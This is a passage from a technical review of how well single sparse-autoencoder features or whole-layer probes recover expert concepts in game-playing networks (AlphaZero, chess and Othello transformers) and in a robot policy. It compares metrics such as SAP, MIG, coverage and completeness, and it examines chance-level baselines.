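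The same problem affects features that do carry information. Suppose a feature catches 90% of pins and raises a false alarm on 5% of the positions without one. If half the positions contain a pin, its F1 is 0.92. If only 1% do, false alarms outnumber correct detections by more than five to one and its F1 is 0.26, although the feature hasn't changed. So low coverage might mean that the dictionary is poor or that the concepts are rare. To tell which, we need at least the always-on score for each concept.

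Logistic loss has a similar problem in the other direction. A probe that ignores its feature and always predicts the base rate has a loss of 0.693 when the concept is true half the time, but only 0.056 when it is true in 1% of cases. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compare their losses with 0.69, which they note is the right reference point for balanced labels.

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on cases where the concept is present and the accuracy on cases where it is absent. The always-on feature gets 0.5 however rare the concept is, and the feature with 90% recall and 5% false alarms gets 0.925. Researchers still need the precision to know whether to trust an alarm, because most alarms for a rare concept may be false.

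### One carrier or several?

Suppose three features predict two concepts with these R² values:

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Feature 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Feature 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best-feature average is $(0.90+0.60)/2 = 0.75$. It doesn't show that concept A has one clear carrier, while concept B has two that are almost equally good.

The Separated Attribute Predictability score, or SAP, captures this difference. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) proposed it in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. For each concept, it subtracts the second-best entry from the best:

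$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \big(s_{(1)c} - s_{(2)c}\big)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.80 for A and 0.02 for B, so SAP is 0.41. B's low gap is informative because features 1 and 2 predict A too differently to be copies of each other. The correlations imply that a probe given both features would explain at least 74% of the variation in B, while neither feature alone explains more than 60%.

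SAP measures concentration by comparing only the top two features. Kumar and colleagues warn that features can score low even when they are well disentangled, with each tracking only one factor behind the data. This happens when two or more features correlate strongly with the same concept and poorly with all the others. A chess player could call both features "pin" without confusion. Kumar and colleagues suggest grouping such features and scoring the groups. Like the Celsius and Fahrenheit features, these duplicates are a problem mainly for someone who wants to set their values.

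For yes-or-no concepts, Kumar and colleagues replace R² with balanced accuracy. A useless feature then scores about 0.5, so a perfect pin feature surrounded by useless ones has a gap of only 0.5. Features that barely vary get a score of 0 instead. Kumar and colleagues also fit the lines and cut-offs on the test examples. This should do little harm with a few features and many examples, but it would inflate the scores in a dictionary of thousands of features.

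Using straight lines causes errors both ways, as Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) showed in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*. They took two concepts spread evenly between −1 and 1 and gave each its own feature, equal to the concept raised to the 15th power. The match is one-to-one, and anyone who knows the feature's value can work out the concept exactly, but SAP was only 0.32. Next they made two features equal to the two concepts and added a third equal to the sum of their 25th powers. Each concept now affects two features, yet Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP of 0.98. (Calculating it from their formulas gives about 0.90, which is still high.)

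The mutual information gap, or MIG, is similar but doesn't assume a straight line. The entropy $H(y)$ is the amount of uncertainty about a concept before anyone looks at the feature. The mutual information $I(y;f)$ is how much of that uncertainty the feature removes. MIG is the difference between the best feature and the second best, as a share of the total:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{I(y_c; f_{(1)}) - I(y_c; f_{(2)})}{H(y_c)}$$

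MIG also measures concentration, and it passed both tests set by Sepliarskaia and colleagues. But a feature can get a perfect score and still be awkward to use. For example, a feature might be near 3 for a pin, near 8 for an attacked queen without a pin, and 0 otherwise. It removes all uncertainty about the pin, but no single cut-off separates pins from everything else. MIG is also hard to estimate. The usual method sorts the values into bins, and the result depends on the bin width. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, adding noise pushed values into neighbouring bins and lowered the score even when each feature still matched one concept.

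The two gap scores can differ widely, as they do for a robot's joint angle. The angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 when the joint completes a turn, so a network may do better to store its sine and cosine. Neither value alone identifies the angle. Carbonneau and colleagues got a MIG of 0 for this arrangement because the two features are equally informative. But they got a SAP of 0.6, because a straight-line fit on the sine explains 61% of the variation in the angle and one on the cosine explains none.

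Eastwood and Williams took a different approach in 2018. They start with a model that predicts each concept from all the features at once, and read from it an importance weight $R_{ic}$ for each feature. Their completeness score asks how evenly a concept's importance is spread over the $d$ features:

$$C_c = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_{ic}\log_d p_{ic}, \qquad p_{ic} = \frac{R_{ic}}{\sum_j R_{jc}}$$

Completeness measures how concentrated importance is across all the features, not just the top two. It is 1 when one feature has all the importance and 0 when every feature has the same amount.

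The logarithm's base raises completeness scores in large dictionaries. If two features share a concept equally, completeness is 0 when there are only two features, 0.89 when there are 512 and 0.92 when there are 8,192. Even a concept spread equally over 64 features scores 0.54 in a dictionary of 8,192. A researcher can't compare completeness between a layer's units and a much larger dictionary without allowing for this.

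Carbonneau and colleagues also tested what happens when two identical features each copy a concept perfectly. The last four rows of this table show their results, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

| Score | What it measures | Result for two identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-feature R² | Neither | 1 |
| One-feature logistic loss | Neither | Same as for one copy |
| Sparse probing with k = 1 | Neither | Same as for one copy, or worse if the first probe splits its weight between the two |
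| Coverage | Neither | Same as for one copy |
| SAP | Concentration | 0 |
| MIG | Concentration | 0 |
| Completeness | Concentration | 0.7 or 1, depending on the model |
| Disentanglement (Eastwood and Williams) | Selectivity | 1 |

Completeness was 0.7 when the importance weights came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It was 1 with lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero and can put all the weight on one copy. Lasso also gave scores above 0.3 for both completeness and disentanglement when the features were pure noise.

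### Does the feature respond to other concepts?

SAP, MIG and completeness all compare features within one column of the table, but measuring selectivity requires comparing concepts along a row. Feature 1 in the example predicts A with an R² of 0.90 and B with 0.60, so someone who reads it as "A" will often be looking at B. SAP does not measure this, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that one feature can capture two concepts even when SAP is high.

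Eastwood and Williams measure selectivity with their disentanglement score, which applies the completeness formula to a row:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} q_{ic}\log_K q_{ic}, \qquad q_{ic} = \frac{R_{ic}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

The overall score is an average of $D_i$, weighted by each feature's total importance. It is 1 when every feature matters for only one concept. Even a little importance spread over other concepts can lower it a lot. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider 11 features, each with 80% of its importance on its own concept and 2% on each of the other ten. These features score only 0.6, although most people would call them quite selective.

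Correlated concepts are a more serious problem, because they make even a perfect feature look unselective. In the example, feature 1 could predict both concepts that well only if A and B had a correlation of at least 0.53. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking the labels for such correlations before concluding that the feature is unselective.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove that when concepts are correlated, requiring each feature to respond only to its own concept weakens the match between features and concepts. They compare the best linear rearrangements of a set of features under different constraints, and show that stricter constraints can weaken the match but never improve it.

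Constraining features to be distinct can make them match their concepts much less closely. For example, suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8. Without constraints, each feature can equal its concept, so it predicts that concept with an R² of 1 and the other with an R² of 0.64. If the two features must be uncorrelated with each other, these values fall to 0.80 and 0.20. If each feature must be uncorrelated with the other's concept, they fall to 0.36 and 0. So a researcher can't demand both a near-perfect match and zero correlation with a closely related concept. A fairer test of selectivity is whether a pin feature responds to attacked queens more than pins themselves would predict.

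### Lost information and scattered information

A low single-feature score can have several causes, and the gap scores don't distinguish them. Suppose a concept's best feature has an R² of 0.30 and the next best has 0.01, which gives a gap of 0.29. The layer might barely represent the concept, or it might represent it perfectly, with the other 70% of the variation spread over 70 uncorrelated features that explain 1% each.

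A whole-layer probe settles that question, but it doesn't explain why a sparse autoencoder's individual features might score lower. In the chess network that Karvonen and colleagues studied, for example, a whole-layer probe predicted whether the side to move could give check much better than any single feature did. The autoencoder might have failed to capture some of the information, or it might have captured all of it but spread it over many features. We can't tell which from these two scores alone.

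Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, used a series of probes on a small language model, Pythia-160M, to distinguish information the autoencoder lost from information it spread across features. The first probe uses the original activation. The second uses the autoencoder's reconstruction of that activation, and a drop in performance means the autoencoder lost information the probe was using. The third uses the full code, which is the list of all 16,384 feature values. The last probes use only five, two or one of the features, chosen by their weights in a larger probe. If the full-code probe does well and these do badly, the autoencoder has kept the information but spread it across features.

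There is no similar reason to expect a drop between the rebuilt activation and the full code. The rebuilt activation is $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, so a probe that takes a weighted sum of its entries computes

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

This is also a weighted sum of the features, so a probe on the full code can in principle do anything a probe on the rebuilt activation can. In practice, the full-code probe has many more weights to learn and may do slightly worse if labels are scarce.

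Deshpande used the ladder to compare an ordinarily trained autoencoder with one that had an additional penalty for changing what simple linear probes could predict from the activation. In separate experiments on GPT-2 small, this penalty had reduced the disagreement between probes fitted to the original and reconstructed activations by about 11%, without reducing reconstruction accuracy. If preserving more readable information also concentrated it, the second autoencoder should have done better at the bottom of the ladder.

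The additional penalty did not improve recoverability from one feature. The comparison covered 113 labelled tasks in 60 families and used AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true case a higher value than a random false one. Probes performed almost equally well on the two autoencoders' rebuilt activations, and on their full codes. With five features, the autoencoder with the additional penalty was worse by 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), and it showed no gain with two features or one. This is poor evidence that the penalty does harm, because the five-feature difference is tiny, was reversed in 29 of the 60 families, and comes from a single pair of autoencoders. The results are better evidence that a dictionary can preserve more of what probes can read without making individual features match the labelled concepts better.

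## What have these tests found in agents that play games and act?

The best-known evidence that a game-playing agent represents expert concepts comes from AlphaZero, and it concerns whole layers of the network rather than single features. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero partly because it learned without human games and plays at a superhuman level when it combines its network with a search through possible continuations.

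McGrath and colleagues trained a probe for each concept at every block of AlphaZero's network and at many points during training. As a baseline, they trained probes on the network's input, which encodes the board directly. The baseline matters because some concepts are easy to compute from the input. For example, a weighted sum of the input can count White's queens, so a probe that counts them from a middle layer shows only that the network has kept that information. Many concepts, including some from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, were easier to predict from the internal activations than from the input, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

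Many of the concepts became predictable at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing most rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, the material on the board was the main predictor of AlphaZero's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. But the match with human concepts was incomplete, and the positions with large prediction errors had features in common.

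These results provide little evidence about single features, because each probe could use the whole layer. Rotating one of AlphaZero's layers, as in the example of networks A and B, would change the scores of individual units but not that of an ordinary whole-layer probe. McGrath and colleagues used sparse probes, which favour using few activations, but they did not limit each probe to one. They also measured which parts of the input tended to vary with a unit's activation. That can suggest what a unit responds to, but it doesn't measure how well the unit predicts an expert concept.

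### Chess and Othello networks that continue transcripts

Karvonen and colleagues did score single features, but in networks that were not trained to win. Their chess network learned to continue transcripts of human games. Their second network learned Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of enemy discs that they trap between two of their own. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so learning strategy would not have helped it. Neither network receives the board as input. Both choose moves, so they are agents in a broad sense, but the results may not carry over to a network that learned to win.

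The catalogue of chess concepts had 768 yes-or-no properties for piece positions, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. It also had a dozen strategic properties, such as pins and forks, and two more for each square, which recorded whether the opponent threatens it and whether the side to move can legally move there. The Othello catalogue had 128 yes-or-no properties, one for each colour on each square.

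Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only when it was White's turn, because features tended to track properties from the point of view of the player to move ("my king is pinned"). They also ignored pieces on their starting squares, because a network can predict those from how far into the transcript it is. An autoencoder trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 at reconstructing the position when those pieces were counted and 0.01 when they were ignored.

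They then trained over 500 autoencoders for each game on activations taken after the sixth of eight layers, and scored them in two ways. Coverage, as before, is the average F1 of the best single feature for each concept. Board reconstruction can use several features for each property. It first finds every feature that is at least 95% precise for a property on 1,000 games. It then predicts the property on another 1,000 games whenever any of those features fires.

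The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose ten features each have a precision of 95% for "white pawn on e4", but each fires on a different tenth of the positions that have one. Each feature alone has an F1 of only 0.18. If we predict the pawn whenever any of the ten fires, the F1 is 0.97.

The best results for the positions of pieces and discs were as follows.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
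|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Whole-layer probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained networks had the same design but random weights, so the gap between them and the trained networks is good evidence that the features reflect something the networks learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction shows that most of the information was in the dictionary, but not in one feature per concept. Many features fire only for combinations of pieces, which helps explain this.

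Results for individual chess concepts varied much more. In this table, "several features" is the reconstruction score, and the last column gives the best single feature for the untrained network.

| Concept | Whole-layer probe | Several features | Best single feature | Best single feature, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Side to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
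| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Side to move has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Side to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| A given square is a legal destination | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Side to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Side to move can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
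| A given piece is on a given square | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

(The scores for pieces on squares are lower here than in the previous table, 0.41 and 0.67 against 0.48 and 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

The perfect score for check is less impressive than it looks, because the notation used as the network's input marks a move that gives check with a plus sign at the end. This sign appears a few characters before the point where Karvonen and colleagues recorded the activations, so the feature might just track the sign. Training clearly mattered, since the untrained network scored only 0.13, but the network didn't have to infer from the board that the king was under attack.

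En passant is a better example of success. This rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares and landed beside it. No symbol in the notation marks the capture as available, so the network has to combine the last move with the positions of its own pawns. One feature identified when en passant was available with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.06 without training.

Other high scores are much weaker evidence, because even the untrained network scored 0.93 for having a queen and 0.81 for having both bishops. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to correlations with the move number or with simple patterns in the text. For "could give check", training raised the best single-feature score only from 0.52 to 0.54. A feature that is always on would score 0.52 if the concept were true on 35% of boards.

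The whole-layer column isn't strictly comparable with the single-feature column. In the untrained network, the whole-layer probe scored 0.00 for pins and 0.19 for "could give check", which is worse than the best single features. This is probably because coverage uses the cut-off with the highest F1, whereas a probe with an ordinary cut-off will almost always predict "no" for a rare concept. If so, the table understates how well pins and forks can be recovered from the whole layer in the trained network.

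Karvonen later tried the same measures on the raw units inside the network's MLP. In each layer of these networks, an attention step brings in information from earlier in the transcript, and an MLP then processes each point separately. The units did surprisingly well in Othello, although autoencoders were better at reconstructing the board. Units inside an MLP are a fairer comparison than coordinates of the activation between layers, which have no special status.

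### How much depends on the autoencoder

Single-feature scores depend on the dictionary as well as the network, so a low score might only mean that the dictionary is poor. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries of 8,192 features had better coverage than dictionaries of 4,096, even when the two scored similarly on the usual measures of autoencoder quality. They also improved coverage by gradually changing the training penalty to bring it closer to a count of active features.

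Later comparisons disagree about how much the type of autoencoder matters. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied both measures to the chess network and found no significant difference between its own design, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, and four others. The nested design did somewhat worse when 150 or more features were active at once.

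*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of autoencoder on the sixth layer of the Othello network. Each had 8,192 features, with roughly 180 to 260 active at a time. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, although a whole-layer probe identified the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy. Some of that range may arise because Cao and colleagues chose each autoencoder's settings to get a similar number of active features, not to get the best score. Even so, the range means that a poor result from one autoencoder is weak evidence about the network.

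### Rules that predict features in Othello

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tested the reverse direction, how well facts about the game predict whether a feature fires. Zhang used a smaller network that learned 6×6 Othello from random games. It had six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and activations of 128 entries. When $k$ moves were legal, 99.62% of its top $k$ predictions were legal.

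Zhang used two kinds of dictionary: an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, which predicts a layer's MLP output from the MLP's input through a sparse code. Each dictionary had 8,192 features, many of which never fired. An autoencoder's features represent the information present in an activation, while a transcoder's features represent what the MLP does with that information. The network stayed almost as accurate when either kind of dictionary replaced the part it imitated, so poor training is unlikely to explain the features that nobody could describe.

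For each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree to predict whether it was active. Each tree could apply up to ten yes-or-no tests in a row, chosen from about 700 such as "the opponent has a disc on square 8" or "nobody has played on square 19". This table shows the percentage of features for which the tree's F1 exceeded 0.99 or 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
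|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concludes that early layers contain simple facts and later ones contain complex representations. But the steep decline appears only at the strict threshold. At the looser threshold of 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then rises. Zhang responds that many of the layer-5 trees that pass this threshold are too deep for a person to understand. The number of autoencoder features above 0.99 also rose from 221 in layer 0 to 280 in layer 5, but their share fell because layer 5 had far more active features overall.

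Zhang predicted features from concepts rather than concepts from features. For simple rules, swapping the two doesn't change the F1 score, because F1 treats false alarms and misses alike. For example, one layer-4 transcoder feature matched "the opponent has a disc on square 8" with an F1 of 0.96, so the feature predicts that fact equally well on the same examples.

This doesn't work for rules that combine several facts. One feature in layer 0 fires until someone plays on either of two particular squares, and Zhang's rule for it has a perfect F1. When the feature is off, an observer can't tell which square someone played on. So the 58.1% figure is the share of features that have an accurate description, not the share of expert concepts that one feature can recover.

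The scores may also overstate how well the trees would do on positions from ordinary games. Zhang trained the trees on equal numbers of positions where the feature was active and inactive, but only about 14 (2.5%) of the 543 working transcoder features in layer 0 were active at a time. A rule that is right on 99% of both active and inactive positions has an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample, but 0.83 if the feature is active 2.5% of the time.

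Whole-layer probes showed the opposite trend with depth, identifying the contents of squares with 79.0% accuracy in layer 0, 98.0% in layer 4 and 96.8% in layer 5. So the board was easiest to recover from a layer in which few features had a near-perfect rule. This may be partly because the list of 700 facts was too short. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a combination of 100 trees reached an F1 of 0.90, and Zhang thinks the list lacked the concepts those features track.

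Several features often represented the same concept. One layer-2 feature, which fired when the board was nearly full, had 29 duplicates. Zhang set nine layer-4 features to zero to make the network behave as if the opponent had no disc on square 8. The probability of a move that is legal only without that disc then rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Setting three of the nine to zero raised the probability to 5.55%. This is evidence that the network used these features, but Zhang ran the test on only one position in one game.

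### An agent that looks for a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that learned partly from reward. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees a board of nine coloured shapes and has to put each shape into the correct one of four buckets. It is told whether each move was accepted, but not what the rule is. This version had two possible rules. Triangles, for example, belonged in bucket 3 under the first rule and in bucket 2 under the second. After training, the agent often acted on one rule and switched to the other if its first move failed.

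The concepts were which shape and which bucket the agent had chosen. They are easier targets than a pin in chess because they describe the agent's own action. The activations came from the points where the agent was choosing an object and a bucket, so they had to contain information about those choices in some form. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's preferences among actions, which pushed its features towards the same concepts.

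To score a concept $c$, they first collected the group $D_c(\tau)$ of all features whose precision for that concept was at least $\tau$. They then measured how often at least one feature in the group fired when the concept was true:

$$\text{Recall}(c,\tau) = P\big(\text{some } j \in D_c(\tau) \text{ has } f_j > 0 \,\big|\, c = 1\big)$$

This is a logical OR, because one active feature is enough. With the precision threshold at 0.8, the averages were as follows.

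| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

Almost half of the bucket group's alarms were wrong, although its recall looks perfect and every feature in it was at least 80% precise. This can happen when features catch the same true cases but raise different false alarms. Suppose five features all catch the same 40 true cases, and each raises ten false alarms of its own. Each feature is 80% precise, but together they catch 40 true cases and raise 50 false alarms, so the group's precision is 44%. Combining the average recall and precision into a rough F1 gives 0.75 for the shapes and 0.68 for the buckets.

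The OR also hides redundancy, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A recall of 1 could come from one feature that fires every time the agent chooses bucket 2, or from 50 features that each cover a few of those choices. Only the first would pass a single-feature test, but the group's score can't distinguish the two cases. The results don't include an untrained agent for comparison.

The individual features that Tan and colleagues describe match combinations of concepts. One was most active when the agent put a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected when the agent doesn't yet know the rule. Another was most active when the agent successfully moved a square into bucket 2. Both features are easy to understand, but neither is a feature for "circle" or "bucket 2" alone.

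### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. About half succeeded, and the rest ran to the 520-step limit. The concept to predict was whether an attempt would eventually succeed.

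In their main comparison, Rogers and colleagues averaged the whole first-layer activation and the whole sparse code of a 2,048-feature autoencoder over the last 40 steps, then trained probes on each to predict the outcome. On the held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.80 for the activation and 0.81 for the sparse code, where 0.5 is chance. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the information about success, but this doesn't show whether any single feature contained it.

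They also checked whether warnings came early enough to be useful. They ran the policy several times from saved states to estimate when its chance of success fell to 10% or less and stayed there. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the sparse code and 0.65 for the activation, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

Rogers and colleagues instead judged each feature by ranking attempts by the feature's highest 40-step average and counting the successes among the top 30. They found only one success for one feature and 28 for another.

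These numbers measure something like precision at a very high cut-off. About 242 of the 500 attempts failed, so if Rogers and colleagues ranked all 500, the 29 failures among the first feature's top attempts are at most about 12% of all failures. We can't compare these figures with the AUROC of 0.80, which covers every cut-off and all the held-out attempts.

A feature could also get an extreme success rate without tracking success. The policy completed the moka-pot task 12% of the time, so a feature that recognised only that task would look like a strong predictor of failure. Failed attempts also last longer than most successful ones, which gives a feature more chances to reach a high average. The feature with one success in 30 can't be detecting a single task, because its top attempts came from four tasks. On inspection, it was high when the robot was almost motionless near the object it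 was supposed to move. This is a recognisable stage of failure, and naming the feature after it would probably be more accurate than calling it "failure".

A vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when selected features rose sharply. Across 12 pairs of features and tasks, these descriptions predicted the rises in new clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.58 when Rogers and colleagues shuffled the descriptions. Some descriptions failed completely, such as one about an open gripper approaching a pot, which scored 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

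### Which concepts sit in single features?

Of the studies covered here, only Karvonen and colleagues directly measured both the best single feature and the whole layer for the same expert concepts. The whole layer scored no higher than the best single feature for check, but 0.06 higher for en passant, 0.34 higher for pins and 0.57 higher for the location of a piece. The largest gap was therefore for concepts like "there is a white knight on f3", which are about as simple as chess concepts can be, so the results don't support the idea that simple concepts get their own features and complicated ones don't.

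Single features seem to capture recent events better than they capture pieces and discs. Check and en passant both depend on the move just played, and the most accurate features in Zhang's first layer mainly recorded which moves had or hadn't occurred. Pieces and discs tended to appear in features for combinations or in several features at once. Pins and forks scored poorly in single features, but their whole-layer scores were also mediocre, so the chess network may not represent them well.

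There is less evidence about depth. Near-perfect rules were most common in the first layer of Zhang's network, while whole-layer probes for the board worked best near the end. If the same is true of other agents, researchers who choose the layer with the best whole-layer probe may get one where single features do badly. But Zhang studied only one small network, and the rules described features instead of recovering a fixed list of concepts.

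None of these studies compares the best single feature with the whole layer, concept by concept, in an agent that learned to win. McGrath and colleagues probed whole layers of AlphaZero, which learned to win, and the scores for the Hidden Rules agent, which learned from reward, are for groups of features. The most useful next experiment would be to score each of AlphaZero's units and dictionary features against the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could predict from its layers, with an untrained copy of the network as the baseline.

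## Can a match arise by chance?

Scores such as coverage report the best of thousands of features, and the best score can be high even when no feature represents the concept. If the features are unrelated to the concept and the sample is small, one of them will match the labels by luck. If the layer does encode the concept, any random direction in that layer overlaps with it slightly, and the best of many random directions overlaps with it noticeably. Scoring the chosen feature on new positions detects a match due to luck but not one due to overlap, because the overlap persists on the new positions.

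### Luck in a small sample

Suppose a dictionary has $m$ features, none of them related to pins, and a researcher labels $n$ positions. In that sample, each feature's correlation with the pin label will miss zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, roughly following a bell curve. The chance that a given feature's correlation exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ equal to 1 gives the level that we expect about one feature to reach:

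$$r_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

With 16,384 features and 200 positions, the formula gives a correlation of 0.31, so a useless feature seems to explain about 10% of the variation in the concept. With 10,000 positions, the correlation is 0.04. The formula runs slightly high at these sizes. The number of features matters much less than the number of positions because the formula uses only its logarithm. With 200 positions, a dictionary of 34 million features would raise the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.42.

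The formula assumes that the positions are independent and that no correlation depends on only a handful of them. If a concept rarely changes during a chess game, 10,000 positions from 200 games may contain little more evidence than 200 independent ones. Rare concepts can violate the second assumption. Suppose a concept is true in 5 of 10,000 positions and each feature is active in 5 positions at random. About 40 of the 16,384 features will be active in one of the positions where the concept is true, which gives them a correlation of about 0.2 rather than the formula's 0.04.

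Scoring the chosen feature on held-out games removes this inflation, although with 200 held-out positions an unrelated feature's correlation will still vary by about 0.07 either side of zero. The inflation returns if researchers test hundreds of concepts and report only those with the best held-out scores, because they are again selecting the highest of many scores.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels between games, repeat the whole search, and record the best score each time. A real match should score higher than nearly all of these. This test accounts for the number of features and the rarity of the concept, but it can only rule out chance as an explanation for the match.

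### Random directions overlap with real concepts

Now suppose the layer encodes the pin perfectly along one direction, and its activations vary equally and independently in all $d$ dimensions. The correlation between the pin and a feature that reads some other direction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the same argument gives

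$$r_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

For 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best overlap is about 0.19, or an R² of 0.04. This overlap doesn't depend on the number of labelled positions, so testing on a million of them would only confirm that the random feature does predict pins a little.

An R² of 0.04 is too low to be mistaken for a match, but chance can produce a much higher R² in real activations because they don't vary equally in every direction. If the concept lies along one of the layer's main axes of variation and accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance, the best of $m$ random features has a correlation with it of roughly $\sqrt{2s\ln m}$, provided the variance isn't concentrated in a few axes. When the variance is equal in every direction, $s$ is 1/512. If the concept instead accounts for 1% of the variance, the best random feature has a correlation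 of about 0.44 and an R² of 0.19. A weakly stored concept, with a share below 1/512, gives an R² below 0.04, so the concepts that a network stores most strongly are the easiest to match by chance.

To check whether a match could arise by chance, researchers can keep the trained agent and run the same test on a random dictionary of the same size. Karvonen and colleagues' baseline uses an untrained game network, so it shows only whether the agent learned something, not whether the dictionary did.

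### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison on language models. Their main tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values, and training changed only the encoder.
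- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature read a fixed random direction. Training could still change the threshold at which it became active and the direction it contributed to the reconstruction.

The single-feature test trained a probe on the feature whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples of a concept. The concepts included the sentiment of a product review, the language of a text and the profession of the person described. Guessing would score 0.50.

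The causal editing test measures whether changing features can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, the researchers copied some feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

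These figures are averages over three training runs of one type of autoencoder, with about 160 features active at a time. Where Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random starting direction, the table shows figures for the one they chose for their main results.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | One-feature probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
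| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing result shows why a single-feature score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random feature directions beat guessing by 0.19 in accuracy, and training them added only 0.03. With a second type of autoencoder, full training scored 0.704 and the best frozen version scored 0.702.

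The frozen encoder also shows how far real activations are from the equal-variance case. For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives a best correlation of about 0.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 54% on a balanced yes-or-no task. The frozen encoder reached 64%.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. They compare each score with whichever baseline did best on it, and no single baseline did well on everything. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two types of autoencoder, two language models and three layers in all, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines were as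 good.

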